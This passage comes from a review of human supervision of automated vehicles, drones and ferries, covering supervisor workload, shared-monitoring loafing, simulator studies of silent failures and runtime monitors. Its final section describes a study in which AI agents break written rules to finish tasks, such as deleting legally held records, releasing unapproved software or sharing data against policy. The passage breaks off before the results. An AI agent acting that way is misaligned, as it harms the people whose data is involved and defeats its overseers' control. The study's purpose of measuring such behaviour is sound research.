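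| Dulchinos and colleagues | 4 drones | Watch, and choose a remedy | Present in half the trials |
| Xu and colleagues | 5, 10 and 15 drones | Watch, reroute and fly by hand | Visual and audible |
| Hunt and colleagues | 4 to 24 drones | Spot the drone that vanished | None |

The number of cars one supervisor can handle depends heavily on how long each call for help takes. Coventry's cars each needed help about once every ten minutes. At that rate, the fan-out formula allows 47 cars if the supervisor spends 13 seconds on each call and then passes the car on, but only four if the supervisor has to spend three minutes helping the car. Nobody could watch 47 cars. The first figure shows only that responding to calls left Coventry's participants plenty of spare time, so their limit must have come from watching and judging.

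The studies also differed in how often problems occurred. About every two minutes, Coventry's participants with five cars met a stop designed to need intervention. Dulchinos and colleagues' pilots met one problem in 15 minutes, and Arholm's participants met at most one in half an hour. People responded fastest where problems were most common, as one would expect from research on vigilance, but Coventry's participants also had the most explicit messages. The studies differ in too many ways to separate the effect of frequent problems from that of explicit messages.

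Alerts probably matter most for silent violations. The favourable figures, five to seven cars and five to ten drones, come from experiments in which the vehicles announced most of their problems. When they didn't, people struggled even with fewer vehicles. Most of the NASA pilots missed a battery fault with only four drones, and Arholm's participants felt less aware with several ships than with one. A centre that adopts five vehicles per supervisor on Coventry's evidence is relying on its monitors to raise alerts, as well as on its staff. One person may be able to check far fewer vehicles for unannounced violations, perhaps only one or two in the case of ferries 50 seconds from a breakwater.

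### Two people watching the same automation

A second supervisor can catch failures that the first one misses. If each misses one failure in ten, and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. Engineers use this reasoning when they install duplicate pumps or sensors. It may not hold for supervisors, because knowing that a colleague is also watching can reduce a person's effort, an effect psychologists call social loafing.

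*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, describes two early studies of crews working with automation. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and others compared two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were just as likely to miss a problem that the automation had failed to indicate and to follow the automation when it was wrong. The experiment did not record how closely each crew member monitored the automation, so it could not show whether people made less effort in crews. A 2001 study by Mosier and colleagues also found no obvious advantage for crews.

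Later experiments in Berlin found that people checked automation less often when they believed a crewmate was checking it too. Domeinski and colleagues reported this in 2007, and *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) found the same with 46 people in a simulated chemical plant. In the 2013 study, those who thought they shared the monitoring also missed more of the unexpected failures.

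Cymek and colleagues then tested whether two people who each try less hard might still do better together than one person alone. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which software diagnosed the state of each reaction chamber and proposed an action. Fully checking a diagnosis meant opening two sets of raw data. Participants also had to order chemicals and exchange coolant, so each check took time from those tasks. Some participants were responsible for everything. Others were told that a partner at a neighbouring workstation was doing the same monitoring and that only the team's result would count.

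People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and people working with a partner checked 85 each. Together, the two members of a pair checked an average of 125 different diagnoses, which was not significantly more than people working alone. As the 48 minutes went on, people working alone checked slightly more often, while people with a partner checked slightly less often.

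The figures from Cymek and colleagues suggest that loafing removed about half the benefit of a second person, although they conclude that it can cancel the benefit. If both members of a pair had checked as diligently as people working alone, and independently of each other, together they would have covered about 137 diagnoses, 25 more than one person alone. The pairs actually covered 13 more. The experiment probably had only nine pairs, so it could easily have failed to detect a real improvement. Even so, 13 extra checks is a small gain for twice the staff.

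The software in this experiment never made a mistake, so the researchers measured checking rather than failure detection. The two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) did include failures. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs together did no better than individuals. When people sharing the monitoring expected individual feedback, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs outperformed individuals. Manzey and colleagues had also found that expecting feedback reduced loafing.

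This remedy is harder to apply to silent violations. A control centre can easily record who answered an alert and how quickly, but if a ferry drifts unnoticed and comes to no harm, the centre may have nothing to give feedback about. Where supervisors share the fleet, it may also be unclear whose job it was to notice. The centre could occasionally show a simulated drift on the screens and record who reported it, or record how often each person opened each ferry's cameras. Neither would work well unless the staff knew which ferries each of them was supposed to watch.

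Larger teams could make supervision less reliable. Cymek and colleagues cite a 2004 calculation by Scott Sagan, who assumed that each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. In his calculation, crews of two or three still did better than one person, but larger crews eventually did worse. The result depends entirely on the assumed 15%, but it does suggest caution about a pool of twelve people in which each can assume that someone else is looking.

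People may also loaf when their partner is a machine. In a 2023 experiment described by Gizmodo, people inspecting circuit boards found fewer defects if they believed that a competent robot had already checked the boards. The sessions lasted about 90 minutes, and Robohub quotes one of the researchers, Linda Onnasch, as expecting motivation to fall much more in longer shifts with routine work and little feedback. A supervisor with a runtime monitor is in a similar position, and one who also shares the fleet with colleagues has two reasons to assume that someone or something else will catch a problem.

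### Handing a vehicle to someone else

In a pooled team, the person who notices a problem may not be the one who deals with it. The Coventry experiment divided the work this way, but it did not include the drawbacks of doing so because the second operator was imaginary. The experiment by Veitch and colleagues included a real transfer of control, but from a vessel to a person rather than between two people.

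Handing over the ferry could use up most of the time available. As a rough estimate, if the first supervisor took 13 seconds to respond, as in Coventry, and the second took 29 seconds to understand the situation, as in the off-road trials, 42 of the ferry's 50 seconds would pass before anyone had decided what to do. This doesn't include the time needed to find a free colleague and explain the problem. A centre could avoid much of the delay by letting the supervisor who notices the drift tell the ferry to hold position before handing it over. This rule would also make needless handovers less tempting, since the first supervisor would have time to take a second look.

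None of these experiments varies both the assignment of supervisors and whether violations are silent or signalled, and none directly compares dedicated with pooled supervisors. The choice of assignment could have opposite effects on the two kinds of violation. Queueing calculations favour pooling for signalled violations, because somebody is usually free to respond. When a violation is silent, a pooled team has more people who might happen to look at the ferry, but each of them has less reason to look. In the chemical plant experiment, the benefit of an extra person checking may have slightly outweighed the loss of effort, but those participants were prompted about every 20 seconds to make a specific check, whereas a supervisor watching a quiet harbour has no such check or prompt.

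The Coventry set-up could test this with fairly modest changes. Two or three people could supervise the same fleet, with each car assigned to one of them in some trials and shared by all of them in others. Some cars would report that they had broken a limit, and others would break one and drive on without reporting it.

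## Driving-simulator experiments on automation that fails without warning

Few experiments have tested remote supervisors with a vehicle that fails without warning and keeps driving. Researchers have often tested drivers this way in simulators, where the automation drives and then steers or brakes wrongly without an alert. These experiments study silent failures directly and measure response times to a fraction of a second. However, the participant sits in the driver's seat, watches only one vehicle and has the wheel within reach.

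### Steering that drifts off the road

Mole and colleagues tested 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds and analysed the results of 19. Each person did 192 trials of 15 seconds, in which the car followed a recorded drive along a short straight and into a bend at 18 miles an hour. Between 5 and 9 seconds into each trial, the software added a constant error to the car's rate of turn, phasing it in over half a second to avoid a visible jerk. The car then drifted toward one edge of the three-metre-wide road until the driver pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over.

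The team measured the severity of each failure as the time the car would take to reach the edge if the driver did nothing, and set it by varying the size of the error. Four failures, with times from 2.2 to 9.6 seconds, recurred throughout the session. The team mixed in 24 others, with times of up to 19.5 seconds, so that people couldn't learn a pattern. In half the trials, participants also listened to a stream of spoken letters, pressed a button whenever they heard one of two target letters, and kept count of each. This task took mental effort but didn't require them to look away from the road.

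A driver who always took the same time to react would gain a full second of safety margin for every extra second before the edge. A driver who always waited until the car was, say, two seconds from the edge would gain nothing. The Leeds drivers fell in between. Without the letters, their average margin closely followed a straight line:

time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time to the edge when the failure began.

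For the four recurring failures, the line gives these averages:

| Time to the edge at failure | Reaction time | Time left at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

Drivers thus used up nearly two-thirds of any extra time before they acted. The line can't hold for very sudden failures, because below about half a second it would have drivers reacting before the failure. Mole and colleagues suggest that people add up the error they see and act once the total is large enough, which would make them respond later to small errors than to large ones.

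The model also predicts how much responses vary. The standard deviation of a driver's margin was about 8% of the time to the edge, so the moment of takeover is less predictable when the failure is milder. About 61% of the overall variation came from the same person responding differently from trial to trial, and 35% from differences between people. Hiring only quick people would therefore remove less than half of the variation. About 14% of trials ended before the driver took over, and the model treats those responses as later than the end of the trial instead of discarding them.

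Drivers who listened for letters had about 0.1 seconds less margin. They also turned the wheel about 12% less than drivers with the same margin but no listening task, although a late driver might be expected to steer harder. *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (Louw, Kuo and colleagues, 2019) tested a visual side task instead. Drivers doing that task also responded more slowly to silent failures, and they left their lane more often.

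Cars left the road in only 0.25% of the Leeds trials. To estimate the risk in other situations, the team generated simulated drivers from the model and counted a car as lost if its driver had less than half a second left at takeover. For a failure two seconds from the edge, which could happen if a car stopped turning in a bend, 1.3% of cars were lost without the letter task and 4.4% with it. Mole and colleagues consider these figures a lower limit, partly because their participants met a failure in every trial. Studies of announced takeovers suggest that surprise adds about a second. With this delay, the model predicts that more than three-quarters of such failures on typical British rural and motorway bends would end with the car outside the lane. Nobody has measured whether surprise adds a full second when the failure is silent.

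### Cruise control that does not brake

In *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019) studied braking by 49 drivers who followed a van at 100 kilometres an hour in a moving simulator in Gothenburg. In the first drive, which lasted about 25 minutes, the drivers used ordinary cruise control, which holds a speed regardless of the vehicle ahead. In the second, they used adaptive cruise control, which also brakes to keep a gap of 2.5 seconds. The van braked six times in each drive. In the second drive, the adaptive system did nothing the third and sixth times the van braked.

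Drivers braked much later when the adaptive system failed than when they had ordinary cruise control and knew they had to brake themselves. With either system, they braked sooner when the van slowed harder. They responded faster to the second failure than to the first, which suggests that one failure was enough to make them more watchful.

Afterwards, the team asked drivers what had first alerted them to a failure. Twenty-seven said that the car had not braked as they expected, and 12 said that the gap had closed too far. Nine had noticed no failure, but they apparently still braked, because the analysis of braking times covers all 49 drivers. People can evidently correct a silent failure and mistake it for normal driving, so a control centre that relied on its staff to report such failures would miss some of them.

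To explain the delay, the team modelled braking as a build-up of evidence. As a car closes on a van, the van's image grows in the driver's eye, which psychologists call looming. The image's rate of growth divided by its size is roughly one over the time to collision. Let ε be the looming that the driver sees minus the looming that the driver expects. The evidence *A* then grows as

d*A*/d*t* = *k*ε − *m* + noise,

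and the driver brakes when *A* reaches 1. The gain *k* determines how strongly unexpected looming counts, and *m* stands for all other evidence for or against braking.

The adaptive system could delay braking in two ways. Drivers might expect it to brake, and so count only the looming that a working system would have prevented. Or watching the automation might make them less alert, which the model represents as a lower gain, *k*. The team fitted the model to the first drive and obtained a *k* of 4.8. With the same value, the expectation account predicted the average delay in the second drive well, whereas the alertness account needed a new *k* of 1.6. If the model's noise is left out and the van slows at 3.5 metres per second squared, a driver with a *k* of 4.8 brakes after about 2.8 seconds, when the gap has shrunk by a fifth. A driver with a *k* of 1.6 brakes after about 4.5 seconds, when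 the gap has shrunk by half.

The alertness account scored better on a standard measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, mainly because it better matched the wide spread of braking times. But it also predicts a much shorter delay when the van brakes harder, and the data showed no significant sign of that. Drivers' own explanations fit the expectation account better, and 25 minutes is a short time in which to lose alertness. Expectation therefore seems more likely to be the main cause here, though both could operate at once.

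Every driver used ordinary cruise control first, so they had already practised braking for the van before the adaptive system failed. The van also always braked where the road narrowed to one lane. Both probably made drivers more prepared than they would be on a real road, where the delay may be longer.

### Missing turn signals and a ransom demand

*Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023), a study from Coventry, directly compared silent and explicit failures. Its 37 participants completed three drives in an automated car while doing a word-search puzzle on paper. In one drive, the turn signals failed to show on the car's screen and instrument panel as it overtook another vehicle, and nothing reported the fault. In another, a message on the screen during the same manoeuvre addressed the driver by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin. The third drive had no failure. The car drove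 normally throughout and never prompted anyone to take over, but drivers could take over at any time.

Six of 32 drivers (19%) took back control after the silent failure and 9 of 33 (27%) after the ransom demand, a difference that was not statistically significant. (The software lost the other recordings.) If the two conditions are treated as separate groups, the true effect of the ransom demand could be anywhere from 12 percentage points fewer takeovers to 29 points more. An experiment of this size would have a good chance of detecting a rise from 19% to about 50%, but detecting a rise to 27% would take nearly 400 people per condition. Using the same people in both conditions makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but not nearly enough to detect such a small rise with this sample. The result is therefore not evidence that people respond equally to silent and explicit failures.

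Most people left the car alone in both cases, which was reasonable because it was driving well. Fewer people returned to their puzzle after the ransom demand than after the missing signals, and the difference was significant. The explicit failure evidently held people's attention even when it didn't make them take the wheel. One driver who took over after the demand crashed four seconds after it appeared.

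Only one of the six people who took over after the silent failure reported noticing that the signals were missing, yet nobody took over in the drive without a failure. Payre and colleagues suggest that the lack of feedback from the car made people uneasy during a risky manoeuvre. This explanation is possible, but it is still a guess because only six people took over.

The presence of an alert was not the only difference between the two failures. A ransom demand is alarming in itself, and this one gave no information about the turn signals. To isolate the effect of an alert, researchers would have to give drivers the same fault twice, once with a message that named it and once without.

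### Displays that reveal what the car has missed

No alert can report a hazard that the software hasn't detected, but a display might let the driver see that the software has missed it. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this with 48 drivers in four equal groups. One group had no display. The others saw information projected onto the road ahead: coloured boxes around every object the car had detected, a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, or both. Half of each group drove by day and half by night.

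Each driver experienced six silent failures. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, it was hidden at first, as when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car. The boxes display showed no box around the hazard, and the planned path ran straight into it. Drivers who understood the display could therefore foresee the collision, even though the car had not detected a problem.

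Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events in the paper's summary, on average 1.1 seconds before the collision. The odds of a takeover were about a fifteenth as high at night as by day, and about nine times higher for hazards in plain view than for hidden ones. The displays had no significant direct effect, but Wang and colleagues report an indirect one, in which displays raised drivers' situation awareness and drivers with higher awareness took over more often.

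This indirect effect is weaker evidence than it seems because drivers rated their own awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had avoided the hazard. Avoiding a pedestrian will naturally make a driver feel more aware than hitting one. Self-ratings of awareness are also unreliable in general. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* describes a simulator study in which people using automation overestimated their awareness and recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving. For the planned path, the direct and indirect estimates nearly cancel (−0.342 and 0.327), so there is no sign that this display increased takeovers overall. The boxes did better, with an estimated total effect of 0.44, but only 12 people used each display.

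Drivers who saw the planned path, alone or with the boxes, trusted the car more than those with no display, while the boxes alone raised awareness most. (Awareness was lower at night than by day according to the paper's results, but higher according to its discussion.) More trust is a doubtful benefit when the car continues toward pedestrians. U of T Engineering's *A false sense of security* reports a similar risk from another simulator study with 48 people. Drivers became over-reliant on the automation, especially with a display that combined takeover requests with information about what the automation could handle.

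A remote supervisor could also use displays of this kind, and they might suit a control room better than a windscreen. If the ferry's map showed its planned track, a supervisor who knew about the regatta could see minutes in advance that the track crossed the closed water. The supervisor could also see if the planner had ignored the corridor. A position error would show up only if the track were drawn over the camera picture, where it would not line up with the buoys.

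### A car that heads for a motorcycle

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, asked whether drivers respond better if they never fully give up control. Their 24 participants in Delft wore virtual-reality headsets and held a steering wheel that could push back. The car travelled at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour on a two-way country road, overtaking slower traffic. In each of eight automated drives, the car's planned path cut across a motorcycle's, and the driver had to steer away to avoid hitting the rider.

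In four drives, the driver and the automation steered together, and each could sense the other's force through the wheel. In the other four, they traded control. The automation steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough, then gave way completely, and resumed gradually once the driver had relaxed for a second. Drivers received no warning during the drive in either arrangement, although the team had told them beforehand that the system might cause collisions.

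With shared steering, drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations faster and used less force, but the shortest time to collision with the motorcycle was only 0.35 standard deviations longer. Safety therefore improved much less than reaction time did. Part of the improvement in reaction time may come from how the team measured it. With shared steering, the measurement ended when the driver's force opposed the automation's, whereas with traded control it ended when the driver gained authority over the steering. A driver who already has a firm grip may resist a swerve before deciding to do anything. The time to collision doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that sharing helped.

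Drivers who reacted later felt more in control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted. The researchers suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger movement, which feels more like control. Whatever the reason, people's sense of control seems to be a poor measure of how well they handle a silent failure.

Shared steering would be hard to offer a remote supervisor. It needs a fast, steady link in both directions, and one person cannot steer five vehicles at once. It might help a remote driver who has taken charge of one vehicle, but only after someone has noticed the problem.

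### From the driver's seat to the control room

Whether they are in the car or supervising remotely, people probably respond more slowly to gradual failures, vary from one occasion to the next, and react faster once they have seen the automation fail. The response times measured in these experiments are much less likely to apply to remote supervisors.

Motion is the most obvious thing a remote supervisor lacks. One Gothenburg driver wrote, "I didn't feel or hear the car decelerate", but a supervisor in a control room wouldn't expect to feel or hear braking and would have to see on the screen that the car had failed to brake. The simulators in Leeds and Delft didn't move either, so their drivers had to rely on sight and the steering wheel. In Leeds the wheel turned as the automation steered, which gave drivers information that few remote supervisors have.

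Visual cues should carry over better to remote supervision. *Modeling Driver Behavior During Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, a 2021 project report that built models from crash records and a simulator experiment on silent failures, also stresses that what drivers see is important. Looming is the rate at which an object's image grows relative to its current size, so it is the same on a small monitor as through a windscreen. But an image that covers a few millimetres of a shared screen may grow too little for anyone to notice.

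Like remote supervisors, and unlike real drivers, simulator drivers are in no personal danger. George and colleagues warn that their participants may have taken more risks as a result. In this respect, a simulator may resemble a control room more than it resembles real driving. However, unlike simulator drivers, remote supervisors have real passengers to consider.

The number of vehicles matters far more. These drivers each had only one road to watch, and even those doing a puzzle could look up and see it. By the scanning formula, a supervisor with five screens takes an average of 9.6 seconds to look at the one showing the failure. By then, the car would have reached the edge of the road in even the mildest of Mole and colleagues' recurring failures.

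Delay in the video or the commands reduces the time a remote driver has left at takeover. In the most severe recurring failure, drivers had 1.1 seconds left when they took over. If the two delays totaled 0.25 seconds, a remote driver who reacted just as fast would have 0.85 seconds left.

The ferry's drift is much slower than anything in these experiments. The Leeds trials ended after 15 seconds, but the ferry takes 60 to reach the breakwater. If one extends the Leeds line to 60 seconds, a supervisor who watched throughout would act after 38 seconds, in time to meet the 50-second deadline. The braking model's prediction depends on what caused the delay in Gothenburg. If it was expectation, the supervisor should act after about 15 seconds, because a ferry on course would not approach the breakwater at all and any looming would be unexpected. If it was low alertness, the supervisor would act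 after about 44 seconds, six seconds before the deadline.

These figures come from applying models of steering and braking in cars to a boat drifting sideways, so they are not forecasts. They do show that two explanations can fit a failure lasting a few seconds about equally well, yet give predictions that differ by half a minute for a slow one. An experiment with drifts of a minute or more could distinguish between them. It would also be more useful to a ferry company than further tests at two seconds, because a supervisor watching several vessels will seldom be looking at the right one that soon.

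## Tests of software that detects violations and warns the supervisor

A supervisor of several ferries will learn of most violations in time only if software detects them first. This software, called a runtime monitor, checks a measured variable, such as the ferry's distance from the edge of its corridor, against a rule for which values are acceptable. The simplest rule is a threshold. When the variable crosses it, the monitor issues an alert or starts an automatic fallback. Engineers often set the threshold inside the limit, and the gap between the two is called the margin.

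Some limits concern order and timing. For example, a ferry might have to call the harbour authority before entering a channel and leave the channel within ten minutes. Engineers can write such requirements as formal rules that software checks step by step. The system in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) does this for air traffic control, and reports each violation with the obligation that failed and the observations that show it. Such an alert would save a supervisor some of the work of finding the cause. The researchers ran the system on operational traffic and on reconstructed accidents, but it still needs tests with controllers.

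*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) proposes timing a monitor in two parts. Detection latency runs from the start of the hazard, as judged by something other than the monitor, to the first alert that someone can act on. Intervention latency runs from that alert until a stop, a fallback or a human takeover takes effect. The sum must fit within the time budget. Two monitors can catch the same share of violations even if one always alerts too late.

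### The price of an earlier alert

Suppose a ferry follows a planned line 40 metres from the edge of its corridor on the breakwater side. Wind and waves push it to and fro, so that its distance from the line follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 metres, and it swings across the line towards the breakwater 30 times an hour. With an alert threshold *a* metres from the line, ordinary swings trigger

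30 × e<sup>−*a*²/(2 × 8²)</sup>

alerts per hour, a standard result that engineers call Rice's formula. Nearly all of these are false alerts, because the ferry swings back without leaving its corridor. For a supervisor with five such ferries and an eight-hour shift, and a real drift of half a metre per second, the choices are:

| Margin inside the edge | Time from alert to last useful command | False alerts per shift |
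|---|---|---|
| None | 50 s | Almost none |
| 5 m | 60 s | 0.08 |
| 10 m | 70 s | 1.1 |
| 15 m | 80 s | 9 |
| 20 m | 90 s | 53 |

Each extra 5 metres of margin adds ten seconds of warning, but widening the margin from 10 to 15 metres produces about nine times as many false alerts. If real violations occur once per 100 vehicle-hours, about a quarter of alerts are true with a 10-metre margin, compared with 4% with a 15-metre margin.

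If the monitor waited to see whether the ferry swings back before raising an alert, it would use up nearly half of the 30 seconds that this margin adds, because an ordinary swing past the 15-metre mark lasts 14 seconds on average. Longer swings would still trigger alerts. Sideways speed would not help much either, because the ordinary swings are about as fast as the drift.

### A monitor that gives the car back to a driver

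*Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) describes a threshold monitor in Route 25, a Portuguese autonomous driving project. The monitor disengages the automated driving system and warns the safety driver if the car exceeds 40 kilometres an hour, or if the steering angle passes 175 degrees at more than 25.2 kilometres an hour. Another rule limits how fast the steering angle may change.

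The three scenarios, one for each rule, came from tests with a real car in a restricted area, in daylight and good weather, with no traffic. The paper gives no detection rates or delays, and nobody measured how drivers responded. The paper's purpose was to try out a method of analysing psychological hazards. Senior engineers from the project applied the method to the monitor and listed 14 unsafe control actions, including disengagement without warning. They also set a goal that the system should inform the driver before it disengages. Meeting that goal would require a second threshold below the first, perhaps at 37 kilometres an hour, with the same trade-off as the ferry's margin.

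Disengaging is a doubtful response even with a driver in the seat, because it hands over control just when something has gone wrong. It would be worse with a remote supervisor. Cruise's staff could take three seconds to answer a remote session, and a car going 40 kilometres an hour travels 33 metres in that time. A remotely supervised vehicle therefore needs a fallback it can carry out alone.

### Alerts about tasks likely to fail

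Software can sometimes warn the supervisor minutes ahead by working through the vehicle's plan. *An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams* (Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues, 2019) describes such alerts for robots that explore a disaster area mostly out of radio contact. Whenever a robot reports back, the software simulates the rest of the mission many times from the latest information. It then counts how many of the simulations include an unwanted event, such as a robot entering a risky region or missing a meeting with another robot. If the share passes a threshold the supervisor set, the software raises an alert.

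Rare problems would need a huge number of simulations. The team's shortcut is to force the event that leads to the problem, such as a nearby robot breaking down, and to multiply the share of those simulations that go wrong by the probability of the event itself. In one example, a badly worded instruction could make a robot switch endlessly between exploring and attempting a rescue. Ordinary simulation put the probability at 0.00015 after 20,000 runs, and the shortcut gave 0.00013 after 500. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because 0.00015 of 20,000 runs is only three. (The paper describes the saving as at least a hundredfold, but its own figures suggest 28 to 40 times.)

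Some predictions don't require probabilities. If a robot could not reach a meeting point in time even by travelling in a straight line at top speed, it will certainly be late, and the software can warn the supervisor immediately.

All the results come from simulated missions. Nobody supervised robots with these alerts, and the team left the choice of thresholds for later work. A ferry company could use the same method to simulate a crossing with the forecast currents and warn the supervisor before departure if, say, 5% of the simulated ferries left the corridor. This would not have warned of Tuesday's drift if the current was stronger than forecast.

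Predicting more problems also produces more alerts. In *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003) tried to limit them by having the software estimate each alert's value to the user before showing it. They built assistants for army units with hundreds of members and for small teams of ground and air robots. A delay may threaten one plan but not another, so the software assessed events against the current plan. They also designed it to avoid a cascade of alerts as a team member fell further behind. Domain experts judged fewer than 10% of the alerts unwanted. This is a good result, but it doesn't show how many useful alerts the software held back, because the experts rated only the alerts they received.

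### A cautious manoeuvre before the supervisor takes over

Some hazards depend on what an object means, which thresholds on distance or speed don't account for. For example, a small blue and white flag on a buoy means that divers may be in the water. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) used vision-language models (AI models that take images and text as input) to keep a vessel safe between an alert and human override.

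After an alert, software takes one camera image, marks the water in it and draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay well clear of anything that isn't water. The model chooses a path or tells the vessel to hold position, and gives a brief reason. The vessel follows the choice at one knot until the supervisor moves the joystick. If the model gives no usable answer, the vessel holds position.

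The team tried about 20 models and settings on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. It used an image generator to add the fires and signs to real pictures. The best model scored 0.87 out of 1 for understanding the scene but took 30 seconds, while another scored 0.83 in under six seconds. One of the tested models did the scoring by comparing all the answers, including its own, with descriptions written by people. Models did worst with flags and people in the water, which were small in the picture and easy to confuse with buoys.

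Choosing a path was harder than describing the danger. At least 11 people marked the acceptable choices in each scene. The best model, using a majority vote over three attempts, made an acceptable choice in 68% of scenes and took 16 seconds. Always taking the path furthest to starboard was acceptable in 50% of scenes, and always holding position in 45%. The model's lead over these two rules was only seven and nine scenes, respectively, and is probably somewhat inflated because the team used the same scenes to pick the best of many models and to measure its lead. The models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

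In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the chosen paths took the vessel 0.3 metres nearer the fire after ten seconds but 3.5 metres further from it after a minute, on average. Keeping course would have brought it 4.3 metres nearer.

Five people each did one run on a real five-metre vessel, with a diver's flag as the hazard. All five took control and docked safely, including three who had never driven a boat. But the team raised every alert by hand and planned to bring each person to the controls only after the vessel had begun its manoeuvre. The runs therefore show that the steps from alert to takeover work on the water, but not how quickly a busy supervisor would respond. The model used in these runs took about 30 seconds to choose, and the drifting ferry would cover 15 metres in that time.

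The team tested its alert software separately. One model describes each camera image in a sentence, and the software raises an alert if the sentence differs too much from descriptions of 1,000 ordinary scenes. It flagged all ten edited hazard images and about 4% of 100 ordinary ones. With only ten hazards, the true miss rate could be as high as a quarter. At one image every second or two, a 4% rate would mean 72 to 144 ordinary images flagged an hour, probably in bunches because successive images are alike. For this reason, *Towards Safe World Models* calls for reporting the number of false alerts per hour of operation.

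This software would not have caught Tuesday's drift, because water and a far shore look ordinary. It might have flagged the regatta because of the sails and marker buoys, even though nobody had entered the closure in the route file.

The value of an alert also depends on the fallback it triggers. *RESCUE* (2026) compares the cost of acting on a robot monitor's alarms with the cost of never intervening. In its main tests, with robots that were already good at their tasks, no type of monitor had a lower cost than leaving the robot alone. Replacing an immediate stop and reset with a scripted recovery cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, with the same alarms. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and intervention raised no alarms. Yet the monitors passed on conventional measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 verdicts. Monitoring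 should be more worthwhile on a ferry, where a missed violation can do far more harm than a needless stop, but a control centre would have to work out how much harm each would do before choosing a monitor.

### Filtering commands before they cause a violation

Instead of reacting to a violation, software can change the commands that would lead to one. A common method uses a control barrier function. Let *h* be the ferry's distance from the edge of its corridor. The filter allows the ferry to approach the edge only if

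d*h*/d*t* ≥ −0.05*h*,

so the distance may shrink by at most 5% of its current value each second. At 20 metres from the edge the ferry may approach it at 1 metre per second, at 10 metres at half that speed, and at the edge not at all. If the planner issues a command that breaks this rule, the filter replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it. The ferry then never crosses the edge, provided that the model of its motion is right and that an acceptable command exists. If the current is stronger than the thrusters, none does.

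Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues tested such a filter with 28 people in a flight simulator (*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*). Participants acted as analysts aboard a surveillance aircraft with an automated pilot. They had to classify ships while the aircraft avoided zones around enemy ships in which it would take damage. In one version, the pilot followed a fixed search pattern and the participant had to reroute it around the zones. In the other, route planning and the filter did this automatically.

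With few ships, the aircraft took hardly any damage in either version. With many ships, the filter reduced the damage and made results more consistent, although missions took longer. But sometimes the zones left the filter with no acceptable command. The aircraft then flew on into a zone without warning and took damage unless the participant rerouted it. At least five of the damage scores came from such failures.

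Agbeyibor and colleagues also report that situation awareness fell with the filter when there were many ships. About 70% of participants answered a question about the scene correctly without the filter, and 44% did with it. This comparison is unreliable because the questions differed. One was about how many red targets had appeared, and the other was about which quarter of the area had the fewest ships, which may be harder to answer. Participants spent as much time looking at their displays with the filter as without it.

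A supervisor still has to monitor the filter itself. Software can report immediately when it finds no acceptable command, so the silent failures in the simulator were avoidable. An error in the estimated position is harder to detect. A filter may also hide a developing problem, because a ferry using nearly all its thrust to resist a current looks much like one in calm water. An alert based on how much the filter is intervening would give the supervisor some warning before no acceptable command remains.

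### How often monitors involve a person

Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, report a 2019 survey that asked developers how their systems handled violations and errors. The results were:

| Response to a violation or error | Share |
|---|---|
| Notify a person | 30% |
| Hand control to a person | 20% |
| Take autonomous action | 16% |
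| Respond autonomously and adapt the mission | 14% |
| Treat it like a system failure | 14% |
| Take control away from a person | 3% |

The paper presents these as percentages of the 34 developers who answered. But developers could choose several responses, and the figures add up to almost exactly 100%, so they are probably shares of all answers. In that case, the proportion of developers whose systems notified a person could be well above 30%.

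The most common kind of monitoring in the survey, at 29%, was checking the values and ranges of variables. The survey is a rough guide to current remote supervision. About 40% of respondents who named their industry worked in space, where a system often has to act without help, and only 9% worked on cars. Just 12% of the autonomous components used machine learning.

### Breaking a rule to finish the task

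No threshold on position or speed covers a system that breaks a rule because the rule stands between it and a finished task. The rule may concern permission, which no sensor measures. The best evidence comes from AI agents that work on computers. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, published in November 2026, gave agents three tasks that they could not complete without breaking a written rule:

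- bring a record store under its size limit, which required deleting records under a legal hold
- release software that the release manager had not approved
- send a partner a customer list that included people whose data the privacy policy did not allow the company to share.

An agent could always stop and report the problem instead.

Each of four models did 48 runs in each of six conditions. In one, the agent worked alone. In the other five, the researchers added an instruction to see the task through, and told the agent to keep going up to six times if it tried to stop early. Four of those five also had an overseer, who replied whenever the agent completed a step or tried to stop. The silent overseer's message stated only that there was no response. The assenting one wrote "Okay, continue", and the delegating one expressed trust and told the agent to carry on. The questioning one asked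 whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why. All the overseers were scripts, so no people took part. The agents broke a rule in these shares of runs:

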